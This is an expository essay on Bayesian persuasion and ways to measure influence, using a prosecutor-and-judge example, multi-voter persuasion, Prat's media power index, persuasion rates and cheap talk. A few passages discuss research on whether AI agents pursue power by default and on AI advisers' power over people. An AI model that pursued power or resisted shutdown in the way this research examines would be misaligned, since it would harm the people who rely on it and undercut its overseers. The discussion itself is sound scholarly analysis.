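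The outcome set is also useful to an outsider who sees only what the receiver did. *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion* studies when some information could explain an observed pattern of actions. Suppose an auditor knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and sees that the judge convicts 50 percent. If she is acting on information alone, $x+y=0.5$, and $y$, the share of defendants who are innocent but convicted, must lie between 0.2 and 0.25 to be in the triangle. No information could explain a conviction rate above 60 percent. If the auditor saw a higher rate, he would know that the judge has a different prior or different payoffs from the ones he assumed, or that someone has influenced her by other means.

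### From one goal to every goal

A sender's goal assigns a payoff to each pairing of a verdict with the truth. Only differences between verdicts affect his choice of signal, so let $\alpha$ be his payoff from the conviction of a guilty defendant, relative to an acquittal, and $\beta$ the same for an innocent defendant. Compared with acquitting everyone, an outcome is worth $\alpha x+\beta y$ to him. A linear function on a triangle is always highest at one of the corners, so the most he can get is

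$$\max_{0\le y\le x\le 0.3}(\alpha x+\beta y)=0.3\,\max(0,\ \alpha,\ \alpha+\beta).$$

The three terms correspond to no information, full information and the prosecutor's signal. One of these is optimal whatever the sender wants from this judge. The formula also gives the sender's persuasion gain, because the judge acquits everyone if she learns nothing. The table compares this gain with what he would gain if he could dictate every verdict.

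| Sender's goal | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Persuasion gain | Gain from dictating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict everyone | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Convict only the guilty | 1 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Acquit everyone | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Convict only the innocent | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

The sender in the last row gets nothing from persuasion, because the judge will convict an innocent defendant only if the same recommendation also leads her to convict at least one guilty defendant.

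The optimal value of an agent in a Markov decision process has the same structure. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes each policy by the share of discounted time the agent spends taking each action in each state. The value of a policy is linear in these shares, and the shares that some policy can produce form a convex set with flat sides. The agent's optimal value is therefore the highest value of a linear function over this set, just as the persuasion value is the highest value of a linear function over the outcome set. The main difference is that the receiver's prior and the obedience conditions limit the outcome set.

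### Nested sets and average gains

If a sender's power is described as the set of outcomes it can bring about, the simplest way to compare two senders is to check whether one set contains the other. If sender A can bring about everything that sender B can, A's persuasion value is at least as high as B's for every goal. The converse is also true. If B can bring about some outcome that A cannot, a straight line separates that outcome from A's set, because the set is convex, and the direction of the line gives a goal for which B does better. Oberman uses the same equivalence to rank an agent's situations without choosing a goal for the agent.

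Suppose the judge adopts a stricter standard and convicts only when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. Obedience then requires $y\le x/9$, which leaves a narrower triangle inside the original one. No sender benefits from the stricter standard, and for a prosecutor who wants convictions, the highest achievable conviction rate falls from 60 to 33 percent. Someone who can dictate verdicts can choose any $x$ up to 0.3 and any $y$ up to 0.7, and these pairs form a rectangle that contains both triangles.

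Inclusion does not rank every pair. Suppose one laboratory can only reveal the whole truth or stay silent, and another can only run the prosecutor's test or stay silent. The reformer would rather control the first and the prosecutor the second, and neither laboratory's set of outcomes contains the other's. Averaging over goals does rank them. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so that a sender is as likely to want a conviction as an acquittal in each state. The figures that follow are worked examples, not published results.

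| What the sender controls | Average gain | Largest gain for any goal |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure or silence | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| The prosecutor's test or silence | 0.100 | 0.60 |
| Any signal, with the strict judge | 0.079 | 0.33 |
| Any signal, with the original judge | 0.125 | 0.60 |
| The verdict itself | 0.250 | 1.00 |

The average gain of 0.125 is the mean of the averages for goals with negative $\beta$ and goals with positive $\beta$, which are equally likely. When $\beta$ is negative, the gain is $0.3\max(0,\alpha)$, which averages $0.3\times\tfrac14=0.075$. When $\beta$ is positive, the gain is $0.3\max(0,\alpha+\beta)$. For a fixed $\beta$, $\max(0,\alpha+\beta)$ averages $(1+\beta)^2/4$ over all values of $\alpha$, and this expression averages $7/12$ from $\beta=0$ to $\beta=1$. The gain therefore averages $0.3\times\tfrac{7}{12}=0.175$.

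By this measure, choosing what the judge learns is worth half as much as choosing her verdict. The whole gap comes from cases where $\beta$ is positive, when the sender wants some innocent people convicted, which the judge would never knowingly do. In those cases, dictating the verdict is worth 0.425 on average and informing the judge only 0.175. When $\beta$ is negative, the sender wants innocent people to go free, and informing the judge works as well for him as dictating her verdict.

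The last column of the table is close to another measure that needs no distribution of goals. Oberman defines an AI adviser's power as the most it can change the probabilities of outcomes from what they would be if the person acted alone. For the judge, this is 0.6, the largest change a sender can make to the probability of any event. It is also the largest gain for any goal with payoffs between 0 and 1. The drawback is that a single extreme goal determines the score. A sender who can run only the prosecutor's test scores as high as one who can choose any signal, even though the second sender can also reveal the whole truth.

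### Value, gain and a judge with her own evidence

Now suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.6. The prosecutor's persuasion value is 1 and his gain is 0, and both are misleading measures of his power. The value includes convictions that would have happened anyway. Oberman argues that a measure of power should reflect steering and not luck, which counts against using the value. But the gain of 0 suggests that he is powerless, even though he controls everything the judge will learn. If he wanted acquittals instead, he could get 80 of every 100 defendants acquitted, namely all 40 who are innocent and 40 of the 60 who are guilty.

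Averaging the gain over goals solves this problem, because it includes the goals he doesn't have. At a prior of 0.6 the average gain is 0.167, higher than the 0.125 at a prior of 0.3. Averaging also removes the need to choose between value and gain. If goals are as likely to favor a conviction as to oppose it, the payoff from leaving the judge uninformed averages zero, so the average value and the average gain are equal. (POWER with rewards between 0 and 1 has no such balance, which is why the car seller who could do nothing scored 0.5.)

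Gains for single goals can also mislead when the receiver has her own information. In an example from Bergemann and Morris, a regulator wants to keep a depositor from withdrawing from a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. Suppose the depositor gains 0.9 by staying with a solvent bank and loses 1 by staying with an insolvent one. If he knows nothing else, the regulator can design a stress test after which he never leaves a solvent bank and leaves an insolvent one only 10 percent of the time. If he also has a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time, and the regulator can observe it, he leaves an insolvent bank at least 43 percent of the time. If the signal is right 82.5 percent of the time, that minimum rises to 67 percent.

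Bergemann and Morris report the general result that the outcome set shrinks in every decision problem if and only if the receiver becomes better informed in the sense of the Blackwell order. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains this order, which ranks one source of information above another if it is more useful in all decision problems. Equivalently, the lower-ranked source is a noisy copy of the higher-ranked one. The receiver's existing knowledge makes obedience harder to satisfy, but her ignorance never restricts the sender because he can always tell her more.

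Suppose the prior is the original 0.3 and the judge hears a witness who is right 80 percent of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. She would convict 38 percent of defendants on the witness's word alone. The table shows the position of senders who know what the witness said before they design the investigation.

| | No witness | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor: persuasion value | 0.60 | 0.50 |
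| Prosecutor: persuasion gain | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Defense lawyer: persuasion value | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Defense lawyer: persuasion gain | 0 | 0.28 |
| Average gain over all goals | 0.125 | 0.083 |

The outcome set has shrunk and both persuasion values have fallen, but the defense lawyer's gain has risen from 0 to 0.28 because the witness has created convictions for him to undo. The gain for a single goal can therefore rise while the sender's power, as measured by set inclusion, falls, whereas the average gain falls, as it should.

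A sender's average power over this judge is proportional to how often she would be wrong without him. Without an investigation, she misjudges 30 percent of defendants at the original prior, 20 percent after hearing the witness, and 40 percent when the prior is 0.6. The average gain is 5/12 of her error rate in each case.

### Why bits do not measure influence

Information theory offers a ready-made unit, the bit, for what a signal conveys. The usual calculation is the expected fall in entropy. If the judge's belief in guilt is $\mu$, her entropy is

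$$H(\mu)=-\mu\log_2\mu-(1-\mu)\log_2(1-\mu),$$

which is 0 when she is certain and 1 when she thinks both states equally likely. At the prior of 0.3 it is 0.88. Full disclosure removes all of it and so carries 0.88 bits. The prosecutor's signal leaves her with an entropy of 1 in 60 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.6, so it carries 0.28 bits. It conveys less than a third as much information as full disclosure and produces twice as many convictions.

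Small changes in the signal make the mismatch worse. If the investigation reported 45 percent of innocent defendants as "guilty" instead of 3/7, or about 43 percent, it would still carry 0.27 bits, but the judge would convict nobody. (Empowerment also comes out in bits, but it does not measure how much another party learns.)

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013), in *Costly Persuasion*, use entropy differently, to measure the cost of a signal. They assume that an investigation costs the prosecutor in proportion to the expected fall in uncertainty, measured from a fixed reference belief. The concave closure still identifies the best signal once the cost is subtracted from the sender's payoff curve. In their example, where one unit of entropy (in natural logarithms) costs twice as much as a conviction is worth, the best signal produces beliefs of 0.15 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 0.5. Proving innocence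 beyond doubt now costs too much, and the conviction rate falls from 60 to 43 percent. At five times that cost, the prosecutor does not investigate at all. Entropy can therefore help explain how much persuasion a sender chooses, but it does not measure what he gains from it.

Entropy is only one way to measure information. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of a piece of news in some decision problem. A measure of uncertainty is valid if, in some decision problem, it equals the expected loss from not knowing the state. When both measures come from the same problem, the expected amount of information equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that entropy is a valid measure of uncertainty, because it equals the expected loss of a forecaster who announces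 probabilities and receives a logarithmic score.

The judge's own decision problem gives a different valid measure, the improvement in her chance of a correct verdict. Full disclosure is worth 0.3, since it raises her accuracy from 0.7 to 1. The prosecutor's signal is worth nothing, since her accuracy stays at 0.7, yet it changes her verdict for 60 percent of defendants. No other valid measure can rank the prosecutor's signal above full disclosure, because full disclosure removes all uncertainty. These measures describe what a signal is worth to the receiver, and a sender can have a great deal of influence with a signal that is worth nothing to the receiver.

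Valid measures of uncertainty are more helpful. The judge's error rate is one, because it is her expected loss from not knowing the state, and the average gain is a fixed fraction of it. Part of this link extends to any receiver with finitely many actions. For each goal, the persuasion value is a concave function of the receiver's prior, so the average value across goals is also concave. If goals are as likely to favor an outcome as to oppose it, the average gain equals this average value, except at priors where the receiver is exactly indifferent. The average gain is also zero when she is certain, since nobody can then change her mind. *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing* (2024) shows that any measure that is concave and zero at certainty is the expected loss from not knowing the state in some decision problem. The average gain is therefore a valid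 measure of the receiver's uncertainty, although that decision problem may not be the one she faces.

### Whose goals enter the average

Uniform and independent payoffs make the arithmetic easy, but nothing suggests that real senders' goals are distributed that way. The choice of distribution can reverse a ranking. With uniform payoffs, the laboratory that could run only the prosecutor's test scored 0.1 and the truthful one 0.075. If every sender instead wants either correct verdicts or wrong ones, so that $\beta$ is always $-\alpha$, the truthful laboratory still scores 0.075, but the other scores 0, because its test produces one wrongful conviction for each correct one.

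Tarsney (2025) proves, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, that no complete ranking of options by power can predict, for every distribution of goals he considers, which option agents are more likely to choose. He assumes little more about these distributions than that they favor no outcome in advance. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two options. The first option lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is happy with everything except one bad outcome has a probability of 1 of getting an acceptable outcome from the first option and 5/6 from the second. For an agent that wants only one outcome, the probabilities are 1/3 and 1/2. Which option is more popular therefore depends on which sort of agent is more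 common.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the claim that most goals favor keeping options open. He objects to counting permuted goals, which assign the same rewards to different situations, but not to the POWER average itself. He argues that an agent acts on its own goals, so the behavior of its permuted counterparts is weak evidence about the agent. Someone who would much rather help an old woman across the street than rob her has a counterpart with the opposite preference, but it doesn't follow that the helper could easily have become that person. This is a strong objection to predictions of what agents will do, but a weaker one to measures of what they can do. A prosecutor who would never seek a wrongful conviction still has an investigation available that could produce one, and someone deciding who should control that investigation may want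 to know this.

Another of Thorstad's arguments does apply to average persuasion gains. He imagines replacing an AI agent's single "shut down" situation with a large network of harmless ones, such as different ways of counting sheep. The theorems then imply that most reward functions favor entering that network, although nothing important has changed. Similarly, suppose half of the innocent defendants are left-handed and half right-handed, and the investigation can tell them apart, but the judge doesn't care about the difference. If the sender's payoff from convicting each group is a separate random draw, his average gain rises from 0.125 to 0.159, because he can now choose the innocent defendants reported as "guilty" from whichever group he would rather see convicted. The average for someone who dictates the verdict stays at 0.25. The comparison between informing and dictating therefore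 depends on which differences among defendants the modeler thinks a sender might care about.

Set inclusion avoids both problems. Tarsney shows that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the option with the strictly larger set of possibilities, under any distribution of goals that meets a few conditions. Oberman bases a measure of human power on inclusion to avoid relying on such a distribution. The left-handed defendants make no difference either, since dictating verdicts still allows every outcome that informing the judge allows. Tarsney worries that real options are rarely nested, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Inclusion is easier to apply to persuasion, where giving the receiver more information, making the judge's standard of proof stricter or replacing the sender's evidence with a noisier copy removes outcomes from the set without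 adding any.

We still can't use inclusion to compare the prosecutor's influence over the judge with the regulator's influence over the depositor, because the two outcome sets describe different actions and states. Comparing their influence requires a numerical measure, which requires a distribution of goals. Tarsney's result implies that we should base that distribution on evidence about how these senders acquire their goals, since no neutral assumption will produce a ranking that holds for all of them.

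## Influence over many people and the media power index

If the prosecutor has to convince a majority of three judges instead of a single judge, and can send each a separate message, his best conviction rate rises from 60 to 75 percent. This assumes that each judge wants only her own vote to be right and that everything else stays the same. Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, get the same numbers for a government that wants a committee of three to ban cars on certain days.

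### Three judges

If all three judges see the same report, they end up with the same belief and vote the same way. People who see one public signal can therefore be treated as a single receiver (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy 2023, *Persuasion as Transportation*), so with a public report the prosecutor still wins a conviction 60 percent of the time.

To see what separate messages add, suppose three judges vote on 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty, and a conviction takes two votes. Each judge follows a recommendation to convict only if at least half of the people it covers are guilty, so she votes to convict at most 30 innocent defendants. The three judges therefore cast at most 90 votes against innocent defendants, enough to convict at most 45 of them. Including the 30 guilty defendants, the maximum is 75 convictions.

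The prosecutor reaches this limit as follows. If the defendant is guilty, all three judges get the message "convict". If the defendant is innocent, then with probability 9/14 he picks two judges at random to get "convict" and sends the third "acquit". Otherwise all three get "acquit". Each judge is in the chosen pair two-thirds of the time, so she gets "convict" for an innocent defendant with probability $\tfrac23\times\tfrac9{14}=\tfrac37$. This is the same as in the one-judge case, and it leaves her belief in guilt at exactly 0.5. The conviction rate is

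$$0.3+0.7\times\tfrac{9}{14}=0.75 .$$

The table shows what happens to the 70 innocent defendants under three schemes. In all three, each judge votes to convict 30 of them.

| Messages | 3 votes to convict | 2 votes | 1 vote | No votes | Convictions per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One public report | 30 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Three independent reports | 5.5 | 22.0 | 29.4 | 13.1 | 57.6 |
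| Coordinated private messages | 0 | 45 | 0 | 25 | 75 |

With a public report, every wrongful conviction wastes a vote, because all three judges vote to convict when two would be enough. Independent reports waste even more votes, because many innocent defendants get only one, which is not enough to convict. The prosecutor therefore gains from choosing which judges are wrong about the same defendant, not from privacy alone.

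Arieli and colleagues show that this split holds in general. The sender first chooses how each receiver's beliefs will vary, subject to the same condition as with one receiver, and then chooses, separately for each state, how to match one receiver's beliefs with another's. The second step is mathematically the same as the classic problem of finding the cheapest way to ship goods from factories to customers. Arieli and colleagues also extend the concave closure to many receivers. The extended version is the lowest function that is never below the sender's payoff and that meets a second condition: if it were the sender's payoff, saying nothing would be best at every prior.

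The counting argument works for larger groups too. With $n$ voters, $k$ votes needed and a prior of $\mu_0$, Kerman and colleagues find that the sender's best success rate is

$$\min\Big\{\frac{n+k}{k}\,\mu_0,\;1\Big\}.$$

If the vote must be unanimous, the probability of conviction is $2\mu_0$, and private messages don't increase it. For a simple majority in a very large group, it approaches $3\mu_0$, or 90 percent for the prosecutor. If one vote out of three were enough, he could convict every defendant.

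Private messages also serve goals that were out of reach with one judge. A sender who wants to convict only innocent people gets nothing from a single judge. With three judges, he can have one of them, picked at random, vote to convict each guilty defendant. Those 30 votes convict nobody, but they make 30 wrong votes believable, which is enough to convict 15 innocent people. If we average over goals as before, with payoffs uniform between −1 and 1, the gain from private messages is 0.163, compared with 0.125 for a public report and 0.25 for dictating the verdict. (This is a worked example, not a published result.)

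Under the prosecutor's scheme, each judge still votes correctly in 70 percent of cases, but the panel's verdict is correct in only 55 percent. A judge who cared about the verdict would want to vote differently. Her vote matters only when the other two judges disagree, and they never disagree about a guilty defendant. So whenever her vote matters, the defendant is innocent, and she should acquit even if her message is "convict". Economists call this the swing voter's curse.

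Kerman and colleagues show that the sender can avoid this problem by persuading one more voter than he needs, so that no single vote matters. With three judges, this means persuading all of them, which brings his best rate back to 60 percent. With five, his best rate falls from 80 to 67.5 percent, and with 101, only from 89.4 to 88.3 percent. The published version, *Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters* (2023), sets aside an equilibrium even better for the sender, in which everyone votes his way whatever message they get. No single voter can change that result by switching, but there is little reason to expect voters to behave like this.

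Heese and Lauermann (2021), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, study a large election in which voters want different things and have some information of their own. They prove that, in some equilibrium, a persuader can bring about any result he likes in each state of the world, though there may be other equilibria in which he does worse.

### Attention shares

A newspaper owner's influence depends on who follows his outlets and what else they follow. He cannot choose a separate message for every voter and coordinate them all. In *Media Power*, Prat (2015) builds a measure on this basis, defining a media organization's power as its ability to get voters to make choices they would not have made if its reporting were unbiased. Unlike the AI measures of power, this one is explicitly about influence through beliefs.

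In 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed an index of media concentration that gave each type of media a weight and divided that weight equally among the outlets of that type. The index, which a court later struck down, would have given the *New York Times* and the *Staten Island Advance* the same weight in New York City, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*.

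Prat first measures each source's attention share for individual voters. If a voter follows four news sources, each has an attention share of 1/4 for her, and every other source has a share of zero. A source's overall attention share, $a$, is the average of its shares over all voters. In *Where do people get their news?*, Kennedy and Prat give an example with three equal groups of voters. The first group gets all its news from one television channel. The second follows another channel and a newspaper, and the third follows a different newspaper and two websites. Each of the six sources reaches a third of voters and has half the audience for its type of media, so the usual statistics are the same for all six.

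| Source | Reach | Attention share | Power index | Largest lead it can erase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first group's only source | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 75–25 |
| Either source of the second group | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 60–40 |
| Any source of the third group | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/8 | 56–44 |

### From attention to votes

To get from the third column to the fourth, suppose candidate B is better than candidate A and a share $\sigma$ of all true news items favors B. Each voter remembers one item, drawn at random from the sources she follows, and votes for the candidate it favors. If all reporting is unbiased, B gets a share $\sigma$ of the votes and wins whenever $\sigma$ is above one-half.

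Now an owner who wants A to win drops every item that favors B from his outlets. With probability $a$, a voter's one item comes from him and favors A. B's vote share falls to $(1-a)\sigma$. The owner can still prevent B from winning as long as this is no more than one-half, so the highest $\sigma$ he can overcome, $\bar\sigma$, satisfies $(1-a)\bar\sigma=\tfrac12$. His power is the lead that B would have had at that point:

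$$\Pi=\bar\sigma-(1-\bar\sigma)=2\bar\sigma-1=\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

An owner with half of all attention has a power of 1, the maximum, because he can get A elected however bad A is. Power also rises faster than attention. If the two sources of the second group merged, their joint attention share would be 1/3 and their power 1/2, which is more than the sum of their separate scores of 1/5 each. Prat's *Can we measure media power?* gives the example of an election that one party would have won by 61 to 39 under neutral reporting. An owner with an index of 0.22 makes it a tie by moving 11 percent of the votes, so the index is not the share of votes that an owner can shift.

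### The worst case

No one knows how voters would respond to an owner who tried to swing an election, so Prat considers the conditions most favorable to the owner. Under these conditions, the owner cares only about winning, not about profits or reputation. Voters keep following his outlets, and rival outlets don't change what they report. There is so much news that he can always print something favorable about the candidate he supports, and voters cannot see how much he has left out.

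Voters also assign some probability to the owner being biased. Prat lets this belief be wrong, and proves that A's vote share reaches its maximum when the probability is close to zero, because voters then take slanted news at face value. If voters are sure of the owner's motives, they ignore his outlets, and his power is zero unless he controls every source. The model therefore allows any amount of influence from zero to the maximum, and the index measures the maximum.

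Reading more news protects voters when media bias is mild but makes them more vulnerable when it is severe. Suppose that 70 percent of true items favor B, and that a voter follows three outlets, one of which reports only items that favor A. Only 47 percent of the items she could see favor B, since $\tfrac23\times0.7\approx0.47$. If everyone in her position remembers one item, 53 percent of them vote for A. If they each remember hundreds, nearly all of them vote for A, because what they remember closely matches the slanted coverage. With four outlets, one of them biased, 52.5 percent of the items favor B, and nearly all heavy readers correctly vote for B. Prat's full worst case assigns each group of voters whichever amount of reading helps the owner more.

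It is also possible to assume that only a share $\nu$ of voters are naive and that nobody else is affected by the bias. The index then becomes

$$\Pi=\frac{\nu a}{1-\nu a}.$$

### Estimates for the United States

Prat calculates the index from the Pew Research Center's 2012 telephone survey of about 3,000 Americans, which asked which news sources they followed regularly. On the simpler version of the index, News Corp, which then owned Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, scores highest at 0.22, followed by Comcast at 0.15 and Time Warner at 0.12. The *New York Times*, the most powerful newspaper, scores 0.03. In the full worst case, the three companies' scores rise to 0.42, 0.33 and 0.29. News Corp's score of 0.22 corresponds to a 22-point lead, which is larger than the winning margin in almost every US presidential election, so Prat cannot rule out that News Corp could have decided most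 of them.

But the evidence on Fox News's actual effect suggests much less influence. Prat uses a 2007 study by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, who compared towns that had Fox News on cable by 2000 with towns that did not. They found that its arrival raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The top of that range corresponds to an index of 0.014, since moving 0.7 percent of the votes changes the lead by 1.4 points. Fox News's attention share was 16.3 percent, so the formula implies that about 8.5 percent of voters are naive. Even this small index would give Fox News a 9 percent chance of changing the winner of a presidential election, given how close those elections had been over the previous fifty years. The newspaper studies Prat relies on find no such effect, which implies that no readers are naive.

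The figure of 8.5 percent is fragile. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found that the Fox News effect in presidential elections grew between 2000 and 2008. Prat uses an earlier draft of that paper to calculate a power index of 0.087 for Fox News. He says this implies that over 80 percent of voters are naive, but his own formula gives about half. Either share is several times larger than the first estimate, and the index depends on the share almost one for one.

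### Thirty-six countries

Kennedy and Prat extend the index to 36 countries using an online survey that the Reuters Institute and the polling firm YouGov carried out in January and February 2017. More than 72,000 people said which news sources they had used in the past week. In the average country, the most powerful organization has about 12 percent of attention and an index of about 0.15. The table shows some examples, and its last column gives the share of voters who would have to be naive for the organization to shift 1 percent of the vote.

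| Organization | Reach | Attention share | Power index | Naive voters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, United Kingdom | 79% | 25% | 0.34 | 8% |
| MediaCorp, Singapore | 83% | 22% | 0.29 | 9% |
| News Corp, United States | 46% | 10% | 0.12 | 19% |
| Facebook, United States | 52% | 6% | 0.06 | 34% |

Facebook reaches more Americans than News Corp does but has about half as much power, because people who get news on Facebook tend to use many other sources as well. It still ranks among the top three organizations in 14 countries. Of the 88 organizations that ranked in the top three in at least one country, 72 worked mainly in television and only 4 mainly on the internet.

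Media owners also have more potential influence over some people than others. A man with a high income and a graduate degree follows about ten sources, while a woman with a low income and no college degree follows about six. Each source therefore gets a larger share of her attention, so an owner who slanted one would have a better chance of changing her vote.

The results depend heavily on how the survey was done. In a face-to-face survey of British adults by the regulator Ofcom in 2016, the BBC's index was 0.65, almost twice as high as in the online survey. News Corp's fell from 0.22 in Pew's telephone survey to 0.12 in the online one, though the two surveys were five years apart. People who answer online surveys use more internet sources, which reduces every other source's share. The data also don't include how long people spend with each source, so a channel someone watches for three hours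 a day counts the same as a website they visit once a week.

### How the index differs from the persuasion value

The persuasion value and the media power index both measure what someone could achieve by controlling what other people learn, but they make nearly opposite assumptions about the audience. The judge knows the prosecutor's aims and methods but can still be persuaded, because the prosecutor must report whatever the investigation finds, which makes a "guilty" report real evidence. Prat's media owner has no such obligation, so a voter who knew his motives would expect him to drop every unfavorable item and would learn nothing from his outlets. His power therefore depends entirely on what voters don't know about him.

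The persuasion value depends on the sender's goal, while Prat's index assumes that a media owner wants to elect a chosen candidate regardless of quality. Because his model treats the candidates symmetrically, an owner's score is the same whichever candidate he supports, so the index doesn't need to average over those two goals. But an owner who only wanted the better candidate to win would have no power under this definition, because unbiased reporting already achieves that.

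The persuasion gain is measured against a receiver who learns nothing, while Prat measures media power against voters who get unbiased news. By Prat's standard, the prosecutor with one judge would get credit for only 30 of his 60 convictions per 100 defendants, because an honest investigation would have produced the other 30. The reformer, whose persuasion gain is 0.3, would get zero. Prat's comparison suits a regulator who worries about manipulation. It is less suited to measuring control over information, because someone who could have withheld all information but chose to tell the truth has that control too.

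The persuasion value and the media power index are both upper bounds. The persuasion value is exact for one receiver whose prior and payoffs are known. The media power index covers many possible kinds of voters, and power over the real electorate may be far below it. The true upper bound could also be higher than Kennedy and Prat's figures. They use only the simpler version of the index, which in the American data was about half the full worst case. They may also have missed some ownership links, and they don't count people who hear about a story from a friend who watched the channel.

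### Influence that actually happened

A third measure starts from what people did. The persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow used in a 2010 review to compare studies of advertising, fundraising, media and campaigns, is the percentage of people who changed their behavior among those whom a message reached and who had not already been going to do what the sender wanted. Researchers estimate it by comparing a treatment group, $T$, with a control group, $C$:

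$$f=\frac{y_T-y_C}{e_T-e_C}\cdot\frac{1}{1-y_0}.$$

Here $y$ is the share of each group that did what the sender wanted, $e$ is the share that received the message, and $y_0$ is the share that would have done it with no message. Suppose a channel reaches 20 percent of voters in some towns and none in others, and the party it favors gets 51 percent of the vote in the towns with the channel and 50 percent in the towns without it. Dividing the 1-point difference by 20 percent gives an effect of 5 points on viewers. Half of the viewers would have voted for the party anyway, so the channel persuaded 10 percent of the other half.

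In the courtroom example, where the report always reaches the judge, the persuasion rate is the increase in the share of defendants convicted because of the prosecutor's investigation, divided by the share the judge would otherwise have acquitted. If the prosecutor's investigation reports only a fifth of innocent defendants as "guilty", the rate is 44 percent, although he could have reached 60 percent. The persuasion rate measures the effect of the message he sent, which can be smaller than the persuasion value, the effect of the best message he could have sent. A media owner who has never slanted the news can therefore have a high power index but no persuasion rate to measure.

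Kennedy and Prat cite persuasion rates of 6 to 20 percent from the 2010 review. They suggest these rates make it plausible that enough voters are naive for large media organizations to matter, though they call the evidence "hardly conclusive". The evidence is weaker than that, because people can be persuaded without being naive. The prosecutor's best signal has a persuasion rate of 60 percent with a fully rational judge. A persuasion rate of 20 percent could mean that a fifth of the audience believed slanted news, or that the news contained useful information.

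## Limits on commitment, knowledge and computation

The prosecutor gets 60 percent of defendants convicted only because the law stops him from changing the report after he sees the evidence. If he could change it, he would report every defendant as guilty, the judge would ignore him, and his persuasion value would fall from 0.6 to 0. The calculation also assumes that he and the judge share a prior, that he has enough different messages to send, and that he can work out which signal is best.

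### Cheap talk

Economists call communication cheap talk when messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff and the sender hasn't committed to a rule for choosing them. The standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced in 1982, also describes most persuasion in ordinary language. Suppose the prosecutor learns whether the defendant is guilty and then tells the judge whatever he likes. If one message made conviction more likely than the others, he would always send it, so all the messages he uses must give the same chance of conviction. The probability the judge assigns to guilt averages 0.3 across these messages, so at least one must leave it below 0.5 and lead her to acquit. The chance of conviction is therefore zero after every message he uses.

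Lipnowski and Ravid generalized this argument in 2020 to any sender whose payoff depends only on the receiver's action. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, explain the result using the same graph as the concave closure. A committed sender can join points on the graph with any straight line, but a sender without commitment can use only horizontal lines, because all his messages must be worth the same to him. The most he can get is

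$$\bar v(\mu_0)=\max\{s:\ \mu_0\text{ is an average of beliefs }\mu\text{ with }\hat v(\mu)\ge s\}.$$

This function, called the quasiconcave closure, fills in any dip between two higher parts of the graph, up to the level of the lower of the two. The prosecutor's payoff has no dip, so talking gets him no more than staying silent.

Cheap talk can help a sender who likes more than one outcome. Suppose one of two equally likely suspects, A and B, committed a crime. The judge convicts a suspect if she is at least 80 percent sure of his guilt, and the prosecutor gets 1 if she convicts A and 0.6 if she convicts B. If he says nothing, she convicts neither and he gets 0. With commitment he could get 0.85 on average, by making the judge either certain that B is guilty or 80 percent sure that A is. With cheap talk he can get 0.6. When he accuses A, the judge is exactly 80 percent sure and convicts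 only 60 percent of the time, so the prosecutor expects 0.6 from accusing either suspect and has no reason to prefer accusing A.

The reformer, who wants only correct verdicts, doesn't need commitment. He has no reason to lie, so the judge can believe him, and his gain is still 0.3. Only senders who want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent gain anything from cheap talk. If we average over goals as before, with payoffs uniform between −1 and 1, they make up a quarter of all senders and gain 0.15 on average. The overall average therefore falls from 0.125 with commitment to 0.0375 without it, so in this example 70 percent of a sender's average power over the judge comes from his commitment.

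### Reports the prosecutor can sometimes change

Lipnowski and colleagues also study the cases between these two extremes. The sender announces a signal, and with probability $\chi$ the report follows it. Otherwise he sees the state and chooses the report himself. The receiver knows $\chi$ but can't tell whether the report she gets followed the signal or was chosen by the sender.

Whenever the prosecutor can choose the message, he reports "guilty". Let $y$ be the share of innocent defendants whom an independent report calls "guilty". As before, the judge convicts only if "guilty" reports cover at most 3/7 of innocent defendants overall:

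$$(1-\chi)+\chi y\le\tfrac37 .$$

The prosecutor can make up for his own interference by commissioning a more honest investigation, with a lower $y$. The most honest one has $y=0$, and the condition then becomes $\chi\ge\tfrac47$.

| Chance that the report is independent | Innocent defendants called "guilty" by an independent report | Innocent defendants called "guilty" overall | Defendants convicted |
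|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 43% | 60% |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0% | 43% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The prosecutor therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants if the report is beyond his influence at least 4/7 of the time, and none otherwise. Being able to change more of the reports never helps him.

The stricter judge, who needs to be 90 percent sure, convicts only if "guilty" reports cover at most 1/21 of innocent defendants, so the report must be independent at least 20/21 of the time, or about 95 percent. The power to persuade her is therefore much easier to lose than the power to persuade the other judge, but their persuasion values, 0.33 and 0.6, do not show this.

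Lipnowski and colleagues prove that a sudden collapse like this happens for some prior and some level of independence whenever commitment benefits the sender. However, it almost never happens right next to full commitment, so a very small chance of interference usually reduces his payoff only slightly or not at all.

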